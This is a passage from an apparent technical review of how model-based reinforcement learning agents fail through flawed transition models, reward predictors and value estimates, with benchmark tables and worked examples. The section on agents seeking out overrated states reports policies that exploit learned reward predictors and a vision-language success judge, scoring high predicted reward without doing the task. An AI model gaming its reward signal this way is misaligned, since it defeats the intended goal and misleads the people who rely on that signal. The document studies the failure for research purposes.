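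The benefit disappeared on Meta-World, a set of robot-arm tasks, where the new tasks had new reward functions but the same dynamics.

| Success rate | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero with image reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| New tasks, no practice | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| New tasks, after practice | 80.1% | 94.1% | 97.5% |
| 45 training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
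| New tasks, no practice | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |
| New tasks, after practice | 78.1% | 76.7% | 81.7% |

The steep drop without practice is weak evidence about the transition model. The agent had received no reward on the new tasks, so even with a perfect transition model it had no way to tell what they required. Anand and colleagues point out that discovering the new reward may be the main obstacle even during practice. They also suspect that the model was inaccurate outside the behaviour that the training tasks required, but the success rates can't distinguish between the two explanations.

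### Familiar parts in new combinations

The benchmark *AnyGoal* (Nam, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) removes this ambiguity by giving the planner an image of the goal. It builds eight new tasks from four standard ones without changing the physics. Every position, angle and action in the new tasks is within the range covered by the training data, but many of the combinations are rare in that data. In the training data for Push-T, for example, an agent far from the block nearly always moves towards it. In the new task Avoid-T, the agent has to reach a corner without touching the block.

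Such data permit a shortcut. If the expert always takes the action $\pi(s)$ in state $s$, then a model of the form

$$\hat T(s, a) = T(s, \pi(s))$$

makes no errors in training, although it ignores the action $a$ completely. It predicts what the expert would do next, which is useless for comparing actions. Nam and colleagues looked for signs of this by changing the action while keeping the state fixed. LeWorldModel's internal representations changed less in regions where the expert's behaviour was more uniform. So a model trained on observations can also depend on the training objective, through the behaviour that produced its data.

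They tested five models that work from images, all trained only on the standard tasks. Three further predictors received the true positions and angles from the simulator, so a faulty encoder can't explain their failures. A CEM planner used each model to reach goals 25 steps away. The table gives the percentage of successes for four of the image models and the range for the three predictors. (The fifth, IRASim, succeeded on only 5 percent of ordinary Push-T episodes, which left little room for a decline.)

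| Task | LeWorldModel | Sensorimotor World Model | DINO-WM | DriftWorld | Given the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Push-T (training task)** | 85 | 85 | 74 | 43 | 89–93 |
| Avoid-T: move without touching the block | 27 | 85 | 11 | 0 | 99–100 |
| Stack-T: push the block into a new pose | 46 | 32 | 41 | 19 | 54–71 |
| Anti-goal: push the block away from its usual goal | 57 | 51 | 42 | 14 | 76–81 |
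| **Insert-Peg (training task)** | 27 | 70 | 35 | 63 | 71–74 |
| Avoid-Peg: move around the box | 28 | 74 | 37 | 69 | 81–92 |
| Extract-Peg: pull the peg out | 6 | 24 | 11 | 19 | 17–25 |
| **Cube (training task)** | 31 | 73 | 60 | 31 | 21–30 |
| Cube-Hop: move without the cube | 7 | 75 | 89 | 49 | 58–95 |
| Cube-Diagonal: grasp the cube by its edges | 27 | 52 | 55 | 35 | 11–19 |

On Avoid-T, the transition model probably did not cause the failures. LeWorldModel's one-step prediction error was only 1.4 times its level on Push-T, and DINO-WM's was 1.1 times, yet both models' success rates fell by about 60 percentage points. The predictors given the true state solved nearly every episode. This suggests the problem was the encoder, or the use of latent distance as a planning score. TwoRoom, the fourth standard task, gives similar evidence. On a new route through its two rooms, DriftWorld's one-step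 error was about 1 percent of its usual level, but its success rate fell from 90 to 73 percent.

Tasks that involve handling objects are different. On Extract-Peg, even the predictors given the true state fell from more than 70 percent to 25 percent or less, and their one-step errors were 4 to 54 times as large as on the training task, so the transition model is the most likely cause. Nam and colleagues attribute the difference to how the effects of actions combine. Moving left in free space has the same effect almost everywhere, so a model can reuse what it has learned. But when the hand touches an object, the effect of a push depends on the positions of both, and the training data may not include that combination.

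Some of the decline may not be due to prediction errors, however, because some of the new tasks may be harder to plan. Of the three predictors with the true state, two had errors on Cube-Diagonal about 1,000 times their level on the training task, while the third had a smaller error than on the training task. Yet all three lost a similar amount of success, between 7 and 11 percentage points. Running the planner with the real simulator on the same goals would show how much of the loss comes from the task itself.

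The large ratios can also overstate the failure. On Stack-T, one predictor's squared error rose 476-fold, but only from 0.000005 to about 0.0024, and the planner using it still solved 71 percent of episodes. The benchmark shows that transition models can fail when only the combinations are new, but it can't show that they fail first, because none of these planners has a learned reward predictor or value estimate.

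### Changed physics

*DWM* (Zhang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tests LeWorldModel on a version of Push-T with a tilted table, where the block slides even when the agent does nothing. LeWorldModel succeeded in 94 percent of episodes on the flat table, but in 32 percent when it both trained and planned on the tilted one. Adding examples in which the agent stayed still and only gravity moved the block did not help.

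Zhang and colleagues then added a training objective that separates changes caused by the action from changes that would happen anyway. This cut the prediction error over 20 steps by two thirds and raised the success rate to 44 percent. Nothing else about the planner changed, so part of the original failure must have come from the learned dynamics or the latent states trained with them.

But the shift caused little of that failure. When the strength and direction of gravity differed from those in training, LeWorldModel's success rate was 30 percent, almost the same as before, and the improved model's stayed at 44 percent. Zhang and colleagues attribute the improved model's stability to its separate treatment of gravity, but the original model was nearly as stable without it. A low success rate under changed physics can therefore reflect a weakness already present in familiar conditions, which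 is why the definition by repair subtracts that weakness.

These planners score a plan by its distance from a goal image, so the results don't cover the value estimate, which changed physics also makes outdated.

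## How reward predictors fail on unfamiliar and imagined states

A learned reward predictor can mislead an agent in three ways. It may be wrong about a real state that wasn't in its training data. It may have to score an impossible state produced by a flawed transition model. And a planner or policy may favor actions that lead to states the predictor overrates. Planners that compare imagined outcomes with a goal image don't learn a reward, so they have no reward predictor that could fail.

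More reward data would help with unfamiliar real states, but it can't determine what reward an impossible state should receive. An agent that searches for errors may also find new ones after each correction.

### Errors on real states

Reward ought to be the easiest thing to predict, since it is a single number and the environment supplies the correct one at every step. Timor, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *On Training in Imagination*, measured how quickly reward and transition errors shrink with more data. Their environment was synthetic, with dynamics and rewards that came from fixed random networks, and they trained networks of the same design to imitate each. With $N$ training samples, the squared errors followed

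$$\text{transition error} \propto N^{-0.11}, \qquad \text{reward error} \propto N^{-0.96}$$

Ten times as much data cut the reward error by about 89 percent, but the transition error by only 22 percent. The test states came from the same distribution as the training states, so the result doesn't cover distribution shift. Every sample also came with an informative reward.

Rare rewards are much harder to predict. *DreamSmooth* (Lee, Abbeel and Lee, 2023) found that DreamerV3's reward predictor missed most of the rewards in the survival game Crafter and many in three robot tasks. Suppose an agent receives a reward of 1 at a single step. Always predicting 0 gives a total squared error of 1. Predicting the 1 a step too late gives an error of 2, because the predictor misses the real reward and adds a false one. Predicting no reward is therefore safest when, for example, the camera doesn't show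 exactly when a block touches a bin.

In a task with several stages, the predictor did not reliably detect the second stage, so the agent got stuck after the first. A larger reward network made almost no difference, and showing the rare rewards more often in training helped only partly. Smoothing each reward over neighbouring steps before training worked better, since it reduces the penalty for a slightly mistimed prediction. Prediction improved, and so did performance on all three robot tasks. In Crafter, the predictor became more accurate on 15 of 19 achievements, but two of the three smoothing methods lowered the agent's score. Lee, Abbeel and Lee suspect that the predictor had also started predicting rewards that never came.

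They conclude that reward prediction is a major bottleneck. The evidence is suggestive, but smoothing the rewards doesn't isolate the predictor's errors the way replacing its predictions with true rewards would. The agent learns only from the smoothed rewards, and a less abrupt signal may also make values easier to learn. The failure also occurred in familiar conditions, so the definition by repair would subtract it when measuring the effect of distribution shift. The DreamerV3 version they tested trained its critic only on predicted rewards, while the version published in 2025 also uses real rewards from replayed trajectories.

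A later paper, *Optimistic World Models* (2026), instead attributes the weakness of Dreamer-type agents under sparse rewards to poor exploration. It biases the transition model towards rewarding futures, which brought large gains on games such as Private Eye. *DreamerV3-XP* (2025) trains several world models and gives the agent a bonus for visiting states where their reward predictions differ, which sped up learning, particularly under sparse rewards. Both explanations may be right, since an agent that seldom finds rewards has few examples for learning to predict them.

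There is less direct evidence on new conditions. *Grounded Answers for Multi-agent Decision-making Problem through Generative World Model* (2024) trained teams of agents for StarCraft battles with two safeguards, one that kept reward predictions cautious and one that kept the policy close to the recorded behaviour. On four new maps, removing the reward safeguard hurt performance more than removing the policy safeguard. This suggests that overestimated rewards were a problem on those maps, but not whether they were a bigger problem than errors in the transition model.

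### Rewards for impossible states

Talvitie (2018), in *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model*, studied impossible states with a small video game called Shooter. A ship at the bottom of the screen moves left and right and fires at three targets near the top. The player loses 1 point for each shot. A hit in the centre of a target earns 20 points, any other hit earns 10, and the shape of the explosion shows which kind of hit it was.

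The transition model predicts each pixel of the next screen from a small patch around that pixel in the current one. When a bullet causes an explosion, the patches for some of the explosion's pixels are too small to include the bullet, so the model produces a mangled explosion that never appears in the real game.

This screen never occurs in the real game, so its correct reward can't be learned from any amount of game data. Even a reward function that is perfect on every real screen may assign it any value. A hand-written function that checks for the exact shape of an explosion gives the mangled version 0, so shooting appears only to lose 1 point. The most useful reward for planning is 20, because the bullet would have hit the centre in the real game.

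Impossible states also break the division of error into a reward part and a transition part. For one step, with $s$ for the real state and $\hat s$ for the imagined one, that division is

$$\underbrace{\hat r(\hat s, a) - r(\hat s, a)}_{\text{reward error}} + \underbrace{r(\hat s, a) - r(s, a)}_{\text{transition error}} = \hat r(\hat s, a) - r(s, a)$$

If $\hat s$ can't exist, $r(\hat s, a)$ has no correct value, so neither part is defined. Their sum is still defined because $r(\hat s, a)$ cancels.

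Talvitie's error bound uses only this sum. Run the same sequence of actions in the game and in the model, starting from the same state. The average error in the model's $T$-step value is then at most

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1}\, \mathbb{E}\left|\, r(s_t, a_t) - \hat r(\hat s_t, a_t) \right|$$

This bound holds because both values are discounted sums of rewards, so they can't differ by more than the discounted sum of the reward differences at each step. An older kind of bound adds the reward error on real states to a penalty for wrong imagined states, and the penalty assumes the worst possible reward for each of them. If the model generates a mangled explosion but the predictor still outputs the real reward of 20, the new bound includes no error for that step. Talvitie proves that the new bound is never looser than the older one.

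The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic and that the imagined actions don't depend on the state, as when a planner tries random sequences. In an environment with chance events, two runs of the same actions can differ even if the model is perfect, so a difference in reward no longer indicates an error.

The bound suggests training the reward predictor on the model's own imagined states. The agent runs the game and the model side by side and pairs each imagined screen with the reward the game gave at the same step. The predictor then learns to predict a reward of 20 for an explosion even when the model's image of it is distorted.

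Talvitie tested this with a planner that judged each action by 50 random imagined sequences of 20 steps. In the version with small patches, the transition model had already learned to limit the build-up of its errors, but the agent still failed with the perfect reward function. It did somewhat better, but still poorly, with a reward predictor trained on real screens. Once the predictor had trained on imagined screens, the agent did about as well as a planner with a perfect model. Learned rewards also worked better than the perfect reward function in a version where the model could not predict the moving targets.

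In this experiment, oracle substitution made the agent worse. By the definition used here, the transition model had failed and the reward predictor had not. Yet retraining only the reward predictor recovered nearly all the lost return, so the easiest fix may be to retrain a part that has not failed.

MuZero, which came a year later, similarly trains its reward predictor on imagined states against observed rewards, and also adjusts the transition model to fit those rewards. But this training covers only action sequences the agent has tried. He and colleagues found that MuZero's predicted rewards were still far off on unlikely sequences.

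*HaWMPO* (2026) trains robot policies on imagined video, but uses a separate model to score each imagined sequence for signs of hallucination and penalizes the least reliable segments. This protects the policy from false rewards, but it can discourage good actions. In Shooter, for example, a penalty on mangled explosions would teach the agent not to hit the targets.

### When an agent seeks out overrated states

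The best-known case of an agent exploiting a reward predictor also dates from 2018 and involves no transition model. In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) trained agents on nine Atari games without showing them the score. A reward predictor learned from comparisons between pairs of clips, each less than two seconds long. In most experiments a program made the comparisons using the true score, which rules out human error in those cases.

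They then froze the reward predictor from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than agents whose predictor had kept learning. During training, the predicted reward rose while the real score collapsed. The agents were playing the real games, so every state they reached was one the game could produce. The predictor had worked for the agent it was trained with, but the new agent found other states that the predictor overrated.

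When the predictor kept learning, new comparisons marked such behaviour as bad soon after it appeared, and the agent did not exploit the predictor for long. This is close to a test by repair, because only the treatment of the reward predictor changed. However, the predictor was not replaced with correct rewards, and an agent that learns alongside its predictor also has a different training history.

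*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) reprints the graph of this result and argues that distribution shift is a more severe problem for the reward predictor than for the policy, because further training can sometimes repair a policy if the reward is still correct. This claim concerns which part is easier to recover, and it leaves out the transition model and the value estimate.

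Timor and colleagues prove why some reward errors invite exploitation and others don't. Suppose the predictor adds an error $b(s, a)$ to the true reward, and the agent improves its policy by following the gradient of expected return. With $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, the agent on average follows

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) + \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, b(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

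The second term pushes the policy towards states with a positive error, and averaging over more episodes doesn't remove it. Random errors with a mean of zero only make the gradient noisier, and averaging reduces that noise. If episodes have a fixed length, adding the same amount to every reward has no effect, as with model A in the earlier example.

The pattern from Atari has recurred with much larger models. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) used a general vision-language model to judge whether a simulated robot had completed its task. The model often reported success too early, and the trained policy collected high predicted rewards without ever solving the task. *Reward as An Agent for Embodied World Models* (2026) found a similar failure when the world model itself was trained to produce high-scoring videos. Some of its videos scored highly even though the robot in them did not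 do what was asked.

Predicted reward can rise while real performance remains poor because of errors in the transition model, even when the reward predictor is correct. In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026), a humanoid robot had to grab a box. The policy learned to move the hand into a lifting pose, which made the imagined box teleport into its grasp. A high reward for holding the box was correct, and the error was in the transition model. Fine-tuning that model on real data from this policy removed the effect.

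*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in a system where a small image classifier detects success in imagined video. The video may show a successful grasp where the real robot would miss. The main repairs are to the video, not the classifier. WoVR starts some imagined sequences close to the critical moment, so that fewer errors build up, and later updates the video model with data from the improved policy. On four sets of simulated robot tasks, average success rose from 40.5 to 69.5 percent, compared with 50.9 percent for an earlier method that used the same amount of real data. The two methods differ in several ways, so the gain can't be credited to any one repair.

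*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) explains why faults in the transition model and the reward predictor look so alike. It calls a model exploitable if the model ranks one policy above another that does better in the real environment. A wrong reward function can cause the same reversal, and the paper proves that such reversals are practically unavoidable over large sets of policies. To tell the causes apart, an engineer has to check whether the imagined event really happens. The reward predictor is wrong if the event happens but the predicted reward is too high, while the transition model is wrong if the event doesn't happen.

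### Choosing without predicting the outcome

An agent might do better to skip predicting the next state if flawed predictions cause so much trouble. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Predict the Reward, Not the World* for AI agents that write machine-learning programs. Running one candidate program can take hours, so some agents ask a language model to reason about how two programs would train and then name the better one. The paper's alternative, ForeCritic, takes the task and both programs as input and directly outputs the probability that each would score higher.

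The argument is that a predicted outcome contains no new evidence, since the agent computes it from the task and the code it already has. The best possible direct choice is therefore at least as good as any choice based on a predicted outcome. A prediction can also mislead. Suppose program A succeeds with probability 0.8 and program B with probability 0.3. Each run also records ten irrelevant yes-or-no results, which are "yes" with probability 0.1 for A and 0.9 for B. A very limited model that has to use one probability for all eleven entries settles on

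$$\frac{0.8 + 10 \times 0.1}{11} \approx 0.16 \text{ for A}, \qquad \frac{0.3 + 10 \times 0.9}{11} \approx 0.85 \text{ for B}$$

and always picks the worse program. The same model trained only on success picks A.

These proofs apply to ideal choosers and a deliberately limited model, so they don't show that a real network learns better from reward alone. The Procgen results suggest the opposite, because MuZero did better on new levels when it also had to predict observations or latent states.

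ForeCritic trained on 5,000 pairs of programs with known results. It then picked the better program in 79.4 percent of 12,438 other pairs, compared with 54.5 percent for the same model before this training and 53 to 62 percent for general-purpose language models. Most of this gain may come from the training data. A fair comparison would have trained an outcome predictor on the same runs, which the study did not do. For a model of the same size without this training, reasoning about the programs before answering raised accuracy only from 52.8 to 53.1 percent.

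The evidence on new tasks is weak. All 26 tasks in the main test also appear in the training data. When both programs in a pair were new, accuracy was 71.5 percent. Another test used 91 pairs from ten tasks in a different collection, though one of those tasks had also appeared in training. ForeCritic was right in 70.3 percent of judgments and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash in 63.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

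Two of the agents used ForeCritic instead of running programs during their search. They finished 4.4 and 7.5 times faster, and their average scores stayed within 0.01 of the original scores, so they did not noticeably exploit its errors. But they had little opportunity to do so, because they made only 446 comparisons across 30 runs, or about 15 per run, far fewer than a CEM planner makes for a single plan.

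Each choice in the study is a single decision with one final score, so reward and value are the same. The study therefore can't show which would fail first in an agent that plans over many steps.

### Correcting only the reward predictor

Far fewer experiments correct only the reward predictor than correct only the transition model. Gao, Zhang and colleagues, Quan and colleagues, Pandya and others supplied correct transitions alone, while Hamrick and colleagues and He and colleagues corrected transitions and rewards together. Talvitie's 2018 experiment with a perfect reward function is the clearest test of reward alone, but it used only one small game. None of these studies tested the value estimate by supplying correct values.

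One reason for the gap is that many planning benchmarks supply the true reward or a distance to the goal, so there is no learned reward predictor to replace. Another is that the parts are trained together, so retraining with a different reward predictor may also change the transition model. In *World-VLA-Loop* (2026), removing the reward predictor from a robot's video model and retraining the model reduced the agreement between imagined and real video by about 30 percent. In *STORM* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adding reward prediction to the training of a video model reduced a standard measure of video error by more than 75 percent.

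Theory can't fill the gap either. Timor and colleagues derive a bound with separate terms for the two parts,

$$\frac{\varepsilon_{\text{rew}}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\gamma L_r (1 + L_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)\left(1 - \gamma L_f (1 + L_\pi)\right)}\, \varepsilon_{\text{dyn}}$$

where the $\varepsilon$ terms are the largest errors in reward and next state, and $L_f$, $L_r$ and $L_\pi$ measure how sharply the dynamics, the reward and the policy respond to small changes. It applies only if $\gamma L_f (1 + L_\pi)$ is below 1. On their two sets of test problems, the typical real error was 29 and 286 times smaller than the bound, far too loose to say which part costs more return.

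A test that isolates the reward predictor's errors on possible states would have to supply correct transitions first. The agent then imagines only possible states, each of which has a correct reward, so any further gain from supplying correct rewards comes from fixing the predictor's errors on those states. In the hypothetical table of eight combinations, this gain is 5 points, from 45 to 50. Because correct transitions also remove all impossible states, any harm from those states is attributed to the transition model under the definition by repair, even where retraining the reward predictor would be easier.

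## How imagined states corrupt value estimates

A wrong reward for an imagined state distorts the plans that pass through that state. A wrong value can do more lasting damage if the agent trains on imagined experience, because bootstrapping copies the error into the values of real states, where it remains after the imagined trajectory is discarded.

### How Dyna works

Dyna, the classic form of background planning, learns from real and imagined experience in a single loop. In the simplest version, Dyna-Q, the agent keeps a table with a value $Q(s, a)$ for every state and action and repeats five steps:

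1. It takes an action $a$ in state $s$ and observes the reward $r$ and the next state $s'$.
2. It updates the value of that action, with a learning rate $\alpha$ between 0 and 1:
$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\, y, \qquad \text{with target } y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$$
3. It stores the transition and uses it to train the model.
4. It picks a state it has visited before and an action, and the model predicts the reward and the next state.
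5. It applies the same update to the predicted transition.

The agent can repeat the last two steps many times before it acts again. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Dyna-Q as the template for later agents that use neural networks.

Training on imagined states lets an agent learn from less real experience. In a shortest-path task in *Reinforcement Learning*, a 1996 survey, Dyna needed 62,000 real steps to find the best policy, while Q-learning, which learns only from real steps, needed 531,000. But Dyna made about six times as many updates, and most of them relied on its model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out that if the model contains a wrong transition, the agent may reinforce a wrong value many times.

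### A value that experience never corrects

*Hallucinating Value* (Jafferjee, Imani et al., 2020) proposes the hallucinated value hypothesis, which holds that planning impedes learning when it moves the values of real states towards those of simulated states. The argument is that a model may generate states that don't exist. Because the agent never visits these states, their values depend only on how the agent's value estimates were initialized and how they generalize.

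Suppose action $a$ in state $s$ has a true value of 1, and another action, $b$, has a true value of 4. The model wrongly predicts that $a$ leads to a state $u$, which can't occur. The immediate reward is 0, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the value of $u$ started at 10. An imagined update therefore pulls the value of $a$ towards

$$0 + 0.9 \times 10 = 9$$

If the agent's estimate for $a$ starts at the correct value of 1 and $\alpha$ is 0.1, the first imagined update raises it to 1.8. After five updates it reaches about 4.3, and the agent prefers $a$ to $b$.

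Each time the agent really takes $a$, the result pulls the estimate back towards 1. This doesn't change the value of $u$, which is still 10, so the next imagined update pulls the estimate towards 9 again. With one imagined update for each real one, the estimate settles around 5, and with nine it settles around 8. In both cases the agent keeps choosing $a$, the worse action. The error also spreads to earlier states. An action that leads to $s$ without a reward should be worth $0.9 \times 4 = 3.6$, but its value rises to about 4.5 or more.

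A real state that the agent has rarely visited causes nearly the same problem. Suppose $u$ does exist and has a true value of 1, but the agent has been there only once. That visit lowered the agent's estimate of its value from 10 to 9.1, so the target for $a$ is still about 8.2. It would take 21 visits to bring the estimate below 2.

A change in the environment can also turn an ordinary state into one like $u$. If a door closes for good, the agent can no longer visit the room behind it. But an outdated model still predicts that the agent can walk in, so imagined updates keep using the room's old value.

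Values that are too high at least lead the agent to the place where its model is wrong, so the model can be corrected. Values that are too low can prevent that correction. If $u$ had started at −10, the agent would avoid $a$ and might never collect the experience it needs. Jafferjee and colleagues make this point in a longer, later version of their paper.

### Forward and backward models

They compared four kinds of Dyna agent, which differ in the direction the model predicts and the number of steps in each update. A successor model predicts the next state, while a predecessor model takes a state and the action that led to it and predicts the previous state. A one-step update builds its target from the value of the next state. A multi-step update adds up the rewards over several steps, then adds the value of the last state reached.

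| Variant | State whose value changes | State whose value serves as the target |
|---|---|---|
| One-step successor | The state just before the newest prediction | The newly imagined next state |
| Multi-step successor | The real state at the start | The newly imagined last state |
| One-step predecessor | The newly imagined earlier state | The state one step later, which is imagined from the second backward step on |
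| Multi-step predecessor | The newly imagined earlier state | The real state at the end |

Suppose the agent is really in state $s_6$, next to a wall. A predecessor model predicts that it came from $\hat s_5$, a position inside the wall, and before that from $\hat s_4$, the spot where it now stands. The one-step variant moves the value of $\hat s_4$, a real position, towards the value of an impossible one. The multi-step variant skips over $\hat s_5$ and uses the target

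$$\hat r_4 + \gamma\, \hat r_5 + \gamma^2 \max_a Q(s_6, a)$$

The only value in this target belongs to a state the agent has actually been in, so real experience can correct it. The agent may still assign a meaningless value to an impossible earlier state, but no later update uses that value as a target. (If the values come from a neural network, changing one of them can also shift the values of similar real states.)

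A predecessor agent that never goes back more than one step, which Jafferjee and colleagues call the uniterated variant, also avoids imagined targets. It spreads value information more slowly because it discards each trajectory after a single prediction.

Multi-step predecessor updates don't protect against every model error. If the model wrongly predicts that an action in some real state leads to the goal, the agent gives that action a high value, even though the value of the goal is correct. Also, as the later version of the paper acknowledges, several earlier states may lead to the same state, so backward prediction may have no single right answer even in a deterministic environment.

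### Experiments with the four variants

The first test was Borderworld, a grid with a goal in the centre and a border of cells that the agent can't enter. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The researchers gave the agents a model that was perfect except that it let them step into the border. They also initialized values at 1, so that the border cells looked about as good as the goal.

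In the later version, with a grid of 42 by 42 cells and 30 runs per agent, the three variants that use imagined targets collected some reward early on and then almost none. After 100,000 steps, their value estimates were high for the reachable cells beside the border, far from the only reward, and the agents kept walking towards the border. The multi-step predecessor and uniterated variants collected much more reward, and in the 2020 version they also beat Q-learning.

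Q-learning did not fail this way, although real experience couldn't correct its border values either. The arbitrary values were therefore harmless until the model connected them to real states. Planning gradually lowered the border values in two of the three failing variants, so the problem might eventually have disappeared.

Both faults in Borderworld were planted, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is. The paper also covers three standard tasks: Catcher (catching falling objects), PuddleWorld (navigation) and CartPole. The models for these tasks were neural networks trained on 100,000 recorded transitions, and the initial values were random. The table compares each variant with Q-learning when the model stayed fixed.

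| Variant | Catcher | PuddleWorld | CartPole |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step successor | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Multi-step successor | Worse | Worse | Not better |
| One-step predecessor | Worse | Worse | Better |
| Uniterated one-step predecessor | Better | Worse | Better |
| Multi-step predecessor | Better | Better | Better |

Most of these results fit the hypothesis, but on CartPole two variants with imagined targets beat Q-learning. Jafferjee and colleagues suggest this is because the pole starts out balanced, so one-step updates near the start mostly reinforce values that are already right. On PuddleWorld, the uniterated variant did poorly even though it used no imagined targets, probably because it spread values too slowly.

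When the models kept learning during the task, the multi-step predecessor variant remained ahead on Catcher and PuddleWorld, but the variants' performance was closer on CartPole. There, the one-step successor variant did well when it imagined one step and very poorly when it imagined more. Accumulated prediction errors may therefore explain some of the failures, but the learning curves can't separate the two causes because they don't show how many imagined states were impossible.

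Taken literally, the hypothesis is too broad. Ordinary Dyna always moves the values of real states towards those of simulated ones, and with a good model it learns from far less real experience than Q-learning. These updates cause harm when the simulated states have inaccurate values or couldn't follow from the action.

### Rejecting unreachable states

A more direct test is to remove the suspect updates and keep the rest of the agent the same. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding a network that estimates how many steps the agent needs to reach an imagined state. The estimate is zero once the agent arrives, infinite if the episode ends first, and otherwise one more than the estimate for the next state. For a state that can't occur, the estimate keeps growing because the agent never arrives.

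This network could also make errors on states unlike its training data, so a quarter of its training targets were states generated by the model. The Dyna agent skipped an imagined update if the network estimated less than a 5 percent chance that the predicted next state was reachable in one step.

The experiments used one-step Dyna on two grid worlds with deadly lava, with 20 runs for each agent. In one world, the agent has to find a sword and a shield before it meets a monster. In the other, it only has to reach a goal. Skipping the suspect value updates brought the values closer to the optimal ones and significantly improved performance in both worlds. Neither the transition model nor the value estimate was replaced, so the gain came from keeping the model's predictions out of some value updates. Skipping the same number of updates at random would be a useful control, since fewer imagined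 updates might help on their own.

Zhao and colleagues tested the Dyna agents on the same 50 layouts used in training. They tested two other planners, which choose imagined subgoals and then try to reach them, on new layouts with more or less lava as well as on the training layouts. Rejecting unreachable subgoals also improved performance on the new layouts. For one of these planners, only about 3 percent of the proposed subgoals were impossible states, and another 5 percent were real states that the agent couldn't reach from where it was.

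The difference between those two kinds of state helps determine which part is at fault. In the monster game, the agent can't drop the sword once it has picked it up, so it can no longer reach a state without the sword. That state still exists, though, and the agent may have visited it often enough to estimate its value accurately.

### Which part is to blame

In the example with state $u$, the transition model predicts the wrong next state and the value estimate for that state is bad, but neither error does any damage alone. If the model predicted the real next state, the agent would never use the value of $u$. If the value of $u$ happened to be 1.1 instead of 10, the target for $a$ would be about 1, which is correct, even with the wrong prediction.

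If the two errors together reduce an agent's return by 60 points, and fixing either one before training recovers all 60, the separate gains add up to 120, twice the actual loss. The Shapley value then assigns 30 points to each part. In the earlier table of eight combinations, by contrast, repairing the transition model and the value estimate together raised return by more than the sum of their separate gains.

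The value 1.1 for $u$ is harmless but not correct, because an impossible state has no correct value or reward. A simulator can't start from such a state to compute its value, so oracle substitution can repair the transition model here but not the value estimate.

If the imagined state is possible but couldn't follow from the action, the error lies in the transition model alone, as with the humanoid whose imagined box teleported into its grasp. *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* describes a similar case, in which a planner trained inside LeWorldModel learned to exploit grasps that missed a cube, because the model predicted that the cube would attach to the arm anyway. The fix was to run the planner, collect its failures, train the model further on them, then retrain the planner. On the harder goals, success rose from 83.4 to 88.6 percent with LeWorldModel and from 66.6 to 84.8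 percent with another model, PLDM.

Which part appears to be at fault also depends on whether the experimenter substitutes a correct component before or after training. A Dyna-Q agent doesn't consult its model while acting, so once its values are corrupt, giving it a perfect transition model changes nothing, while giving it correct values restores its full return. Substitution after training therefore points entirely to the value estimate as the cause. Substituting a perfect model before training points to the transition model instead, because the corruption never occurs, although values can still collapse for other reasons.

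Both tests are valid, but the first locates the current fault, while the second traces it to its source. If an engineer corrects the values but keeps training the agent with the same faulty model, the problem will probably return.

### Agents that learn mostly in imagination

DreamerV3 seems to contradict the hypothesis. Its critic learns mainly from imagined states, yet *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis et al., 2023) found that it performed well on more than 150 tasks with the same settings.

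One likely reason is that DreamerV3 not only uses the values of imagined states as targets but also trains the critic on those states, which updates their values. These updates depend on predicted rewards, however, so they make the values consistent with the model, which may still be wrong about the world. The agent also keeps collecting real experience, so if it overrates an action and tries it, the model can learn from the result.

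The DreamerV3 paper reports that a randomly initialized reward predictor and critic could produce large predicted rewards at the start of training, which delayed learning. Setting the output weights of both networks to zero reduced the problem. With the same change, $u$ in the example would start at 0 instead of 10, and the imagined update would no longer make $a$ attractive. The DreamerV3 result indirectly supports the hypothesis in a large agent, although the change affected predicted rewards as well as values.

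Also training the critic on replayed real trajectories protects it only partially, because the values added to the real rewards come from imagined returns. The paper's main ablation experiments, which remove one feature at a time, don't isolate this part of the training, so it's unclear how much it helps.

DreamerV3's success is therefore evidence that imagined targets don't always impede learning, though some imagined states may still corrupt the agent's value estimates.

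A later paper, *Density-Guided Bootstrap Boundaries for Latent World-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta and Lee, 2026), changed how far ahead DreamerV3 relies on imagined trajectories. It added two networks that compute a signal intended to detect when a trajectory enters unusual regions of the latent space. Once the signal crosses a threshold, the agent replaces the later predicted rewards with the critic's value at that point, either abruptly or gradually. The table shows the return near the end of training, averaged over ten runs.

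| Task | DreamerV3 | Abrupt cutoff | Gradual cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 946 | 944 | 951 |
| Walker Run | 667 | 744 | 723 |
| Cheetah Run | 653 | 790 | 816 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 823 | 924 | 825 |
| Pong | 20.0 | 20.5 | 20.8 |

In single runs on Walker Run and Cheetah Run, the abrupt cutoff shortened the usable part of the trajectory from 14 steps to between 4 and 7. The higher returns on these tasks suggest that the critic's value for a nearby imagined state was a better target than one based on a longer imagined trajectory. But the cutoff doesn't explain the whole gain. On Cheetah Run, returns also rose when the extra networks were trained without any cutoff, and on Walker Run this version ended with about the same return as the abrupt cutoff.

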